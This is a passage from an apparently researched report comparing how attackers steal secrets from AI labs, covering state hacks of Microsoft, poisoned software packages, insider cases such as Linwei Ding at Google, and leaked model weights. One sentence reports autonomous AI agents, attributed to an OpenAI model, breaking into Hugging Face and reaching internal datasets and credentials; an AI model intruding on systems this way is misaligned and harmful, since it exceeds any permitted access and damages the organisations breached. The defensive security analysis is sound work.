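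Nobody knows how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer and an insider who copied the key when Microsoft made it, and was still investigating them nine months later. Its leading explanation is that the group took the key during an intrusion in 2021. The group had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks. Microsoft then bought the company and gave the engineer a corporate login without noticing the compromise. Between April and August 2021 the group was inside Microsoft's network, looking for material on how the company managed identities, but Microsoft has no direct evidence that it found the key there. Published explanations of how an intruder got in can be guesses, and Microsoft soon realised that part of the account it published in September 2023 was wrong but didn't correct it until March 2024.

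The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security team had written a custom alert for unusual mailbox access, using detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The alert had given false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway. Few if any of the other victims had those logs.

After Microsoft cancelled the key on June 24, it saw the group start phishing the same mailboxes almost at once. The group had used its most powerful method first and then fallen back on an easier one, which makes sense for an attacker that already had the key.

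This operation was a direct attack on Microsoft, but for the State Department, which had trusted Microsoft to run its email, it was a supply-chain compromise. A frontier lab that keeps its email and documents with an outside cloud provider would be in the same position as the department.

### The SVR's guessed password at Microsoft

The SVR, which had compromised SolarWinds, attacked Microsoft in late November 2023 by trying common passwords on a small number of accounts. One worked on an old test account without multifactor authentication. The SVR then gained access to staff email through an old test application with excessive permissions. Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). The attackers had read a very small percentage of its corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. At first they were looking for what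 Microsoft knew about them.

In its initial announcement, on January 19, Microsoft said there was no evidence that the attackers had reached source code. In a March update, Microsoft (2024) reported that the attackers had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. They were also trying to use secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft in some of the emails. Some kinds of attack, including password guessing, increased as much as tenfold from January to February.

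Microsoft sells security products, and its analysts had followed this group for years. Its defences were good where its policies applied, but the SVR found an account they didn't cover. In its guidance for other companies, Microsoft (2024) said that its current rules would have required multifactor authentication if staff had created the account that year. Frontier labs are much younger than Microsoft and have fewer forgotten systems, but they grow quickly, set up many test environments and buy smaller companies, as Microsoft did with Affirmed Networks.

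### The six operations side by side

Preparation here means the time from the first known step to the first attack on the intended victims. Several entries are estimates from incomplete records.

| Operation | Preparation | Exposed | Exploited | Time until discovery | How it was found | Known gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, 2017 | About 5 months | 2.27 million customers | 40 computers | 6 months at the supplier, 1 month for customers | Outside researchers | Footholds at technology and telecoms firms |
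| 3CX, 2022–23 | Possibly over a year | 600,000 customers | Not published | Entry in 2022, found in March 2023 | Security firms noticed the tampered update | Access to some customers; thefts not published |
| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | 28 months | Mainly test versions of Linux | None known | 33 days | One engineer, by accident | None known |
| Notepad++, 2025 | Unknown | Not published; updates went to selected users | At least three organisations | About 6 months | A researcher traced break-ins to the program | Footholds; thefts not published |
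| Storm-0558, 2023 | Possibly 2 years | Almost any Exchange Online account | 22 organisations, 503 personal accounts | About 1 month, possibly longer | A customer's own alert | Officials' email, including 60,000 State Department messages |
| SVR at Microsoft, 2023–24 | Unknown, probably short | Microsoft's corporate email | A very small share of mailboxes | About 7 weeks | Microsoft's security team, from logs | Leaders' email, source code, customers' secrets |

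The two attacks on Microsoft produced the clearest gains, the kind a thief seeking algorithmic insights would want. The upstream operations have fewer documented gains, partly because of who reports them. Avast could count the computers that received its tampered product, but it couldn't see what happened next inside another company's network, and that company had no duty to tell the public.

Neither route clearly stayed hidden longer. The SVR went undetected in Microsoft's email for about seven weeks. Of the two upstream operations, the Notepad++ hijacking went undetected for about six months, but the XZ backdoor, which took more than two years of work, was found after only 33 days.

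### Are upstream attacks a last resort?

One view is that states corrupt suppliers only when a target is too well defended to attack directly. The best example is the SVR, which showed with SolarWinds that it could tamper with a widely used product without being noticed, but three years later was guessing passwords to gain access. It had also broken into Hewlett Packard Enterprise's cloud email in May 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Shares New Guidance in Wake of 'Midnight Blizzard' Cyberattack*. Even during the SolarWinds campaign, it reached some victims without the tampered update. The XZ operation also supports this view, since few attackers would spend 28 months seeking access they could get with a leaked password.

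The opposite view is that upstream attacks have become an ordinary tool. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* describes a group that relied heavily on phishing before it moved to abusing software updates. Its targets included private individuals and a financial organisation in El Salvador, which do not seem to have been hardened. North Korean hackers have used upstream attacks repeatedly, at 3CX and in the 2026 hijacking of the Axios package. Microsoft's profile of the SVR lists both supply-chain attacks and stolen credentials among the agency's usual ways in.

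The Notepad++ compromise seems to me to rule out the strict version of the first view, that states use upstream compromise only as a last resort. A state doesn't use its last resort on a dozen scattered machines, some of which belong to individuals. But "routine" is also too strong if it means frequent. There have been few well-documented upstream campaigns since 2017 compared with the 100 or more OC4 operations a year that RAND thinks a leading cyber power can run.

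The disagreement comes partly from treating all upstream attacks as equally difficult. Altering a large software company's build process without breaking it takes skill and months of study. Taking over the web hosting of a free text editor probably takes far less effort. Many upstream operations also begin with the simple methods they are supposed to replace. Attackers entered Piriform, 3CX and, in 2019, Avast with employees' or leaked logins. A state with a stolen password can often choose whether to use it at the target or at a supplier, and the supplier may be easier.

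Strong login security at a lab probably moves some attackers towards its suppliers, and the easiest suppliers to compromise may be small projects whose tools are installed on developers' laptops. None of the six cases proves that an attacker went upstream after failing to breach the intended victim directly. Investigators would need the attacker's own records to show that.

### Only discovered operations can be compared

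The table includes only operations that somebody discovered, often by luck. Freund wasn't looking for a backdoor, and the State Department happened to have paid for better logs. The two routes probably differ in how often operations go unnoticed.

As an invented example, suppose states ran 100 direct operations and 10 upstream ones. A tampered product leaves copies with thousands of customers, so perhaps half of the upstream operations become public. A direct attack leaves traces at only one victim, which may not notice or may keep quiet, so perhaps 5 percent become public. The public record would then contain five operations of each kind, making the routes look equally common even though states had used the direct route ten times as often.

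The public record could also understate upstream operations. The Notepad++ hijackers sent malware to so few users that the traces they left were closer to those of a direct attack. If other groups copy the method, a smaller share of upstream operations will become public, and the number of known operations could fall while the real number rises.

Times until discovery can also be understated, because investigators can only date an intrusion as far back as the logs go. Microsoft reported that Storm-0558's access began on May 15, 2023, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days. The reported start is 32 days before the State Department raised the alarm on June 16, close to the limit of what Microsoft could see. Commerce Department staff couldn't examine activity from before Microsoft switched on detailed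 logging for them. The Board recommended that cloud providers supply such logs by default at no extra charge, which would help victims notice intrusions and make future comparisons of discovery times more reliable.

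## Court cases and investigations: insiders

An insider usually lives in the country where the theft happened, so prosecutors can put them on trial, whereas investigators rarely get to question state hackers. A trial makes public the thief's messages, job offers and travel dates, along with sworn testimony from the victim's security staff. The fullest record of this kind from an AI developer concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google.

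### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. The files described the design of Google's own AI chips, the chips it buys from another company, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In February 2025 the Justice Department raised the count to more than 1,000 files. Ding took engineering know-how that his job entitled him to read. It is closer to algorithmic insights than to model weights, which were not among the trade secrets in the charges.

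The theft began during a job search. According to The Wire China's trial coverage, Ding started talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies without success, and then with Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. Ding had a video call with its chairman in May 2022 and made his first uploads that month. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Potential investors later heard that he owned 20 percent of Rongshu's stock, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested*. By May 2023 he had left to found his own company, Zhisuan, which then joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups. He did not tell Google about either company.

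Google had many of the usual controls, including two-factor authentication, logs of file transfers, and a rule limiting access to these secrets to staff whose work involved them. Ding was one of those staff, so he already had access. He passed the material through a note-taking program, and a member of Google's security team testified that this removed details its monitoring software relied on. The software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, so even if it wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, staff would have had 60 false alarms to check every day.

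Google also had a system meant to raise an alert when an employee's badge and laptop were in different places. In late 2023, while Ding was in China, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office for him, and Google didn't notice the mismatch.

In early December 2023, Google saw that Ding had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator questioned him by video on December 8. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the case without finding his earlier uploads. Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

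In January 2026 a jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence of that intent or knowledge, but he upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

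On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On October 19 the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four MiraclePlus entities, which are named in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

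A prosecutor told the jury that the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that Google had spent over ten years building, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system from the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anyone. In 2023, one investment firm turned down a pitch from Ding and Rongshu's chairman, partly because it had little technical detail.

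The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That makes the 19 months more worrying, because a careful thief with the same access could presumably have gone undetected for longer.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026 and accused him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) describes a thumb-sized, $13.99 circuit board wrapped in toilet paper. OpenAI found the recorder around September 30, thinks it had been there about two days, and couldn't read its encrypted contents. Executives used the room to discuss research, products and dealings with governments.

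The engineer had no authority to enter the room, according to the Justice Department's account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Prosecutors say cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, and that security staff found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet on October 5. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to help identify him, and reported no sign that anyone had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data.

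On November 6 he pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting spoken communications, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The charge carries up to five years in prison and doesn't require prosecutors to prove that he worked for anyone else.

Prosecutors argued that he might flee, citing his frequent contact with a member of the royal family of Saudi Arabia, his home country, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports. According to a court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), this person was recruiting him for a job on a Saudi AI project. The judge first kept him in jail, then on November 24 allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) quotes a defence motion which said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he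 was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't complete. He is accused of bugging a room, and there is so far no public proof of theft or of a sponsor.

### Lawsuits over departing staff

AI companies also sue former employees. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI too, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the suit against OpenAI because the complaint described misconduct by departing employees but not by OpenAI.

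Such suits are weak evidence of theft, since a complaint gives one side's account and a company may have commercial reasons to sue a rival. But they concern the easiest way to acquire another lab's insights, which is to hire the people who have them. California, where several frontier labs are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. Researchers there can lawfully take their general skills and knowledge with them, but not trade secrets. Ding drew a similar line, but one too favourable to himself, when Rongshu's chairman asked him about Google's internal library. He replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge wasn't once you had left the job.

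### Self-motivated, recruited, coerced and placed insiders

Ding acted for himself. Other insiders act because an outside sponsor pays them, threatens them or gets them hired. This table compares them from the sponsor's point of view. The entries are judgements based on a few cases.

| Kind of insider | Cost to the sponsor | Time to results | Chance of exposure | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
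| Self-motivated | Nothing until someone buys or hires | Can be immediate, but no sponsor chooses when | Moderate: often careless, and needs a buyer or backer | Whatever their job already covers |
| Recruited | Payments from $12,000 to $242,000 in two cases, plus the recruiters' work | Probably months or years | Moderate: payments and messages leave traces | Chosen for their access |
| Coerced | Little cash, but the sponsor needs a hold over the person | Unpredictable | Probably high: the victim has a reason to report it | Chosen for their access, but may help as little as possible |
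| Placed | Low for remote workers, whose employers pay them; high for a trained agent | Weeks to get hired, much longer to earn trust | High for remote workers with false identities, lower for a trained agent | Little at first, more with promotion |

The best-known case of a state recruiting staff at a technology company involves Twitter. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* accuses two employees of looking up private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government, and passing it to Saudi officials. A jury convicted one of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, in August 2022, and the court originally ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the cash and watch he had received. In a separate case, a US Navy sailor sold defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000, according to the Justice Department's *U.S.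 Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years*.

These sums are far below the $2 million per recruit in the cost model. If an insider cost $242,000 and the chance of success were still 0.7, a foothold would cost about $350,000. The hypothetical upstream operation costs about $5.6 million after allowing for its 0.9 chance of success, so it would have to reach 17 frontier labs to be cheaper per lab, which is probably more than exist. But the payments don't include the recruiters' salaries or the cost of approaching people who refused. AI researchers may also be harder to tempt with money than a sailor. According to xAI's complaint, the engineer it sued had sold about $7 million of the company's shares.

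A sponsor may not need to offer a bribe. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide who is asking and why, and Ding's messages show how ordinary the approach could look. A recruiter sent him job openings, a chairman offered him a better title, and the chairman later asked whether he could tell the software team about Google's internal library. No evidence at the trial linked these people to the Chinese government, but an intelligence officer could take the same steps, and an engineer would have little reason to suspect anything until the questions became too specific.

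Almost no public cases at technology companies involve coerced insiders, perhaps because a coerced employee is a victim as well as an offender and may help investigators instead of standing trial. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged eight people over Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign that pressed people living in America to return to China, in part by threatening their relatives. The campaign was not meant to steal secrets, but the same threat could work on a lab employee whose family lives within a government's reach.

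North Korea runs the largest known scheme for placing insiders at companies. Its workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed American identities, and helpers keep the employers' laptops running at addresses in the United States. One helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, was sentenced in 2025 to 102 months in prison for a scheme that placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. That is about $55,000 per company, so North Korea profits from these insiders before they steal anything.

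Most of these workers seem to be there for the wages, but some also take data. In another case, announced in 2025, the Justice Department said remote workers had accessed export-controlled military information at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

False identities can get past ordinary hiring checks. In July 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 said it had hired a North Korean software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4 isolated it within half an hour. Requiring new staff to appear in person would stop most applicants of this kind, but a lab's suppliers may not have the same requirement. It also would not stop a trained agent who applied under a real name with real qualifications.

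### Why court records overstate insiders

Lawsuit statistics make insiders look very common. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (David Almeling and colleagues, 2010) covers just under 400 American cases from 1950 to 2008. In more than 85 percent of them, the accused was an employee or business partner of the secret's owner. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, instead counted publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, and found that 46 percent of the 224 instances involved hacking.

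The two figures are compatible because they count different cases. The lawsuits include many disputes between companies with no foreign government involved, while the espionage list includes thefts of military secrets and hacks that never led to a trial. Neither figure gives the share of thefts from AI labs that involved insiders. The share of insiders found depends heavily on whether a case had to reach a court to be counted.

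A company can sue only a person it can identify, and access logs usually name an employee, while a foreign hacker may be known only by a nickname on a server in another country. Police can usually arrest an insider, but hackers working for a hostile state can stay in their own country, and none of the state operations described earlier has led to the hackers themselves appearing in an American court. Insiders can also escape if they leave the country before they are arrested. The other Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, had gone to Saudi Arabia before prosecutors charged him, and the FBI reached Ding one day before he was due to leave.

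The number of charges from the years of the "China Initiative" also partly reflects prosecutors' priorities. Under that programme, the first Trump administration brought a series of cases against academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed. The Biden administration ended it in 2022.

The same records miss insiders who were never caught. Google found most of Ding's theft only because he had publicly promoted his company. A recruited insider who passes files to a patient intelligence service doesn't need publicity or investors, so the most damaging insiders are probably the least likely to appear in court. Court records therefore overstate insiders' share relative to hackers, but understate how much a disciplined insider can take. It is unknown how far these errors cancel out.

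### Whether prison deters them

Banerjee and Aarne, in their study of tampering, thought insiders only moderately likely to act because severe legal penalties deter them. The sentences vary a great deal:

| Person | What they took | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI data-centre designs | 12 months minus a day |
| Chenguang Gong | Missile-detection technology | 46 months |
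| Peter Williams | Hacking tools, sold to a Russian broker | 87 months |
| Jinchao Wei | US Navy defence information | 200 months |

The Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* covers Gong, a former engineer at a Californian company that supplied the US government. All the longer sentences involved military or intelligence technology, or a foreign buyer. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss. The penalty for taking an AI company's secrets may therefore be much lighter than Banerjee and Aarne assumed, at least when prosecutors can't prove a link to a foreign state. Someone who expects to found a valuable company might accept that risk, although Ding also lost his job and may lose his right to live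 in the United States.

### How serious insiders are at a well-run lab

RAND's panel on algorithmic insights named human intelligence as its top concern, and the Ding case supports that concern. Vetting at hiring would probably not have stopped him, because he joined Google more than a year before he started talking to the recruiter. Limiting access didn't stop him either, since he stole what he was allowed to see. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work against insider threats "horrific".

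Some security staff would draw the opposite lesson, that Google in 2022 was not a well-run lab in this respect and that good vetting and split access would make insiders the hardest route. The OpenAI case offers some support if the prosecutors' account is right. The engineer had no permission to enter the room, so he had to behave oddly in front of cameras, and security staff found the device in about two days. Ding could copy files for a year without doing anything outside his normal work. He tried to open documents he had no permission to see, but only in late December 2023, after he had resigned. Split access may help most by forcing insiders to do something unusual that a lab is more likely to notice, though two cases, one of them unproven, can't establish this.

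Whether insiders are the easiest route also depends on the asset. At a lab that limits access to weights as RAND recommends, recruiting one of the few people who can copy them would be slow and risky, and a supplier or a software flaw might well be easier. A lab can't restrict algorithmic insights as tightly without severely hampering its own research, because people have to know the methods to use them. Outside contractors with access to unreleased models further increase the number of potential insiders. I think insiders are likely to remain the easiest route to insights even at a well-run lab, but that a lab willing to slow its staff down can make them one of the harder routes to weights.

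Some improvements would take little effort. When Google caught Ding with 66 files, it accepted his signed promise and looked no further. If it had searched that day through his previous two years of uploads, it would have found the rest three weeks earlier, while he was still in China and before he moved the stolen files to his own computer.

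## Incidents at AI companies, sorted by route

Few attacks on AI companies end in a trial, and the public learns of most of them from a company's statement, a journalist, or a thief who posts the stolen material online. The table below lists eleven incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which someone misused access to an AI company or got into one without permission. Two of the victims, Mercor and Fireworks AI, are service companies rather than labs. The table leaves out insiders whom US prosecutors charged, including the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room. It also leaves out break-ins that researchers staged, such as the security start-up Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems.

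| Route | Date and victim | Way in | What the attacker reached | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | November 2025, OpenAI | Break-in at Mixpanel, an analytics vendor | Names and email addresses of some developers | OpenAI announced it |
| Supply-chain compromise | March 2026, Mercor | Poisoned LiteLLM package | Reportedly four terabytes, perhaps including labs' training methods | A gang claimed the data; Mercor confirmed a breach |
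| Supply-chain compromise | March 2026, OpenAI | Poisoned Axios package | The process that signs its Mac apps | OpenAI announced it |
| Supply-chain compromise | May 2026, OpenAI | Poisoned TanStack package | Two employees' devices and some credentials | OpenAI announced it |
| Supply-chain compromise | May 2026, Mistral | Poisoned TanStack package | A developer's device and the packages Mistral gives customers | Mistral announced it |
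| Direct intrusion or credential theft | Early 2023, OpenAI | Not public | Staff discussions of AI designs | Press report in July 2024 |
| Direct intrusion or credential theft, then a supplier | October 2026, Fireworks AI | Not public at first, then through a cloud provider | Customers' credentials, billing records and datasets | Fireworks announced it |
| Insider | March 2023, Meta | Probably an approved researcher | Weights of the first Llama model | Somebody posted the weights online |
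| Insider | January 2024, Mistral | A customer's employee | Weights of an older model | Somebody posted the weights online |
| Insider | 2024, ByteDance | An intern | A training project, which the intern allegedly sabotaged | Press reports |
| Insider | April 2026, Anthropic | A contractor's access | Use of Mythos Preview, but not its weights | Press report |

### Three poisoned packages

Software developers build on packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people publish for free. Automated systems often install the newest version of a package without anyone reviewing it. In the spring of 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into several popular packages, and three of these attacks reached companies in the table.

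LiteLLM connects applications to AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and developers download it about 97 million times a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A criminal group called TeamPCP corrupted Trivy, a tool companies use to scan their software for flaws, and used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. In late March the group published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. They were available for about 40 minutes, but VentureBeat, a technology news site, counts nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. The malware collected passwords and keys, including those for cloud services and databases.

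The attack affected Mercor, a vendor that supplies labs with training data from experts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. Another gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to hold four terabytes of Mercor's data and began auctioning it. According to court filings and the gangs' own claims, roughly three terabytes were video interviews and identity documents, and most of the rest was source code.

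The part that matters to the labs would be far smaller. Mercor's files may have included its clients' rules for choosing and labelling data, and their training strategies, which are algorithmic insights. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, says these methods may have been exposed, while VentureBeat states as fact that the thieves took references to Meta's training methods. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. In early April OpenAI was investigating but had not paused its projects, and Anthropic had made no public comment.

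It isn't certain how Lapsus$ got the data. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the gang's claims. Researchers at the security firm Wiz think TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$, so TeamPCP may have collected logins in bulk and Lapsus$ may have used them.

On March 31, within days of the LiteLLM attack, the hijacked version of Axios reached OpenAI. SecurityWeek linked the hijack to North Korea, but OpenAI's statement did not name an attacker. The automated process that ran the package had access to the certificate used to sign OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT's desktop app and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI thought the attackers probably did not steal the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the process received the certificate.

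OpenAI blamed its own configuration. The process did not pin the code it fetched to an exact version, and it had no minimum age for new packages, so it could install one published minutes earlier. The company reviewed every approval Apple had given to software signed with the old certificate and found no unexpected ones. It then gave Mac users 30 days to update.

TanStack, a set of open-source tools for web developers, was attacked next. On May 11 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, VentureBeat reports. It used TanStack's own release system, so the malicious versions carried valid records of where they came from and would have passed the check on how software was built that RAND asks for at SL4.

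The worm got onto two OpenAI employees' devices while the company was still fixing the weakness that the Axios attack had exposed. OpenAI was rolling out a minimum package age in stages, and the two devices didn't have the new settings yet. It had to replace signing certificates for the second time in two months, this time for its phone apps as well as its desktop apps.

Mistral, a French company that trains its own models, reported that the worm had affected a developer's device and that malicious versions of the packages customers use to connect to its models had been published under its name (Mistral, 2026). The JavaScript versions didn't work because they relied on a missing file, but the Python version stole credentials from Linux machines that loaded it. Each set was available for about three hours. Mistral found no effect on its main infrastructure and closed the investigation on May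 14, two days after it published the advisory.

The Mistral case is the clearest public example of an outsider tampering with something an AI developer gives its customers. Compromising one developer's device gave the attacker a way to reach everyone who installed the package during those hours, and such reach makes this route attractive to attackers.

Aviatrix, a cloud security company, says TeamPCP also took nearly five gigabytes of Mistral's internal code, asked $25,000 for it, and threatened to publish it if no buyer appeared within a week. Mistral's advisory dealt with the malicious packages and didn't mention the reported theft. The asking price is a quarter of what the broker Crowdfense offers for a flaw in a firewall. Either the gang doubted that the code was worth much, or it had no access to buyers who would value it, such as a state with its own AI programme.

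Waiting to install new packages would have prevented most of this. The malicious LiteLLM versions lasted about 40 minutes, Mistral's packages about three hours, and the security firm StepSecurity spotted the TanStack worm within 20 minutes. A company whose systems refused any package less than a day old would probably have avoided all of them, and OpenAI said the same about its two devices. The rule also delays urgent fixes, so a lab needs a way to make exceptions. It works only if someone else installs the package first and notices something wrong. It would not have helped against the tampered SolarWinds updates, which customers ran for months.

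An attack on a vendor can also do much less damage. In November 2025, OpenAI announced that an intruder at Mixpanel, which provided analytics for OpenAI's developer website, had copied the names and email addresses of some of the site's users. The intruder didn't enter OpenAI's own systems.

### Chosen targets and bystanders

The attackers don't seem to have picked any of the three packages to reach a particular lab. Companies of every kind use Axios and TanStack, and the TanStack worm infected more than 160 packages, including some from the automation company UiPath. OpenAI wrote afterwards that attackers increasingly target shared software and development tools rather than any single company. The worm's spread supports that account, though it also suits OpenAI to be seen as one victim among many.

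The LiteLLM compromise was closer to a targeted attack. Only people who build with AI models need LiteLLM, so poisoning it is an efficient way to reach AI companies as a group. The worm in May, which Wiz attributes to TeamPCP with high confidence, searched developers' machines for the saved settings of Claude and other coding assistants, where people often keep keys. It also put Claude's name on some of its own changes to get them past reviewers. TeamPCP seems to have wanted AI credentials from anyone who had them.

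Money may explain this. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) describes a crime that Google's investigators call "LLMjacking", in which thieves use a company's stolen keys to run AI models at its expense and resell the access. Victims have faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and some lost $1 million before they cut off the thieves' access. A gang in this business gains little by singling out a frontier lab, because keys stolen from an insurance company, for example, work just as well.

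A lab caught in an untargeted attack is still at risk. TeamPCP briefly held credentials from OpenAI's code repositories, though it had not targeted OpenAI. OpenAI replaced them quickly, but a lab that reacted more slowly could have its credentials sold to anyone, including an intelligence service that was targeting that lab. TeamPCP has said publicly that it wants to work with extortion gangs, and Nolan points to a similar campaign in 2023, in which the gang Cl0p exploited a file-transfer tool and kept extorting victims for months. The table may omit companies that have not yet discovered they were compromised.

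### Break-ins and stolen logins

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where staff discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which carries reporting by *The New York Times*, relies on two people who knew about the incident. Neither explained how the hacker got in, so the route could have been a software flaw or a stolen login.

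The forum was a good place to look for algorithmic insights because people explain things to each other there in plain language, and a researcher's messages may be easier to use than the code they describe.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They didn't tell the FBI either, which gave up the chance to have it check that belief against secret intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at the company, wrote to its board that OpenAI was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, and the two sides disagree about why.

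The Fireworks breaches of October 2026 are better documented. Fireworks runs AI models for other businesses and has more than 10,000 customers. On October 6 it discovered that a criminal group had taken billing information and secrets, the digital keys that let people and programs log in. Later that month attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. On October 24 they used that access to reach the company's development machines and run their own program. They obtained datasets and what Fireworks called other AI-related data.

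The incident also affected Fireworks' customers. Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Notion learned of the incident on November 2 and heard four days later that the attackers might have reached its own customers' data. It then had to investigate the breach at Fireworks, a company its users may never have heard of.

In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached some internal datasets and credentials (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI then said that one of its own models was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

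### People who already had access

Meta released the first version of Llama, its language model, in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody has publicly identified the person, but the most likely source is one of the approved researchers or someone they had shared the files with.

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and users noticed that it behaved much like Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an over-enthusiastic employee at one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Mistral had given the customer the weights, so the leak required no intrusion.

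The 2026 case at Anthropic involved a more valuable model but a weaker kind of access. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because the model was good at finding software flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that members of a private chat group were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, and guessed where the model was.

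Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, and reported that the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through a vendor, and had no indication that the activity went beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. Judging by its wording, Anthropic may have learned of the problem from Bloomberg.

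A contractor who lets friends use a work login counts as an insider, but the attack also depended on the earlier breach at Mercor, a data vendor. A corrupted security scanner led to a poisoned package, then to the Mercor breach, and finally to access to a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. The people who attacked the scanner need not have known that it would lead to the model.

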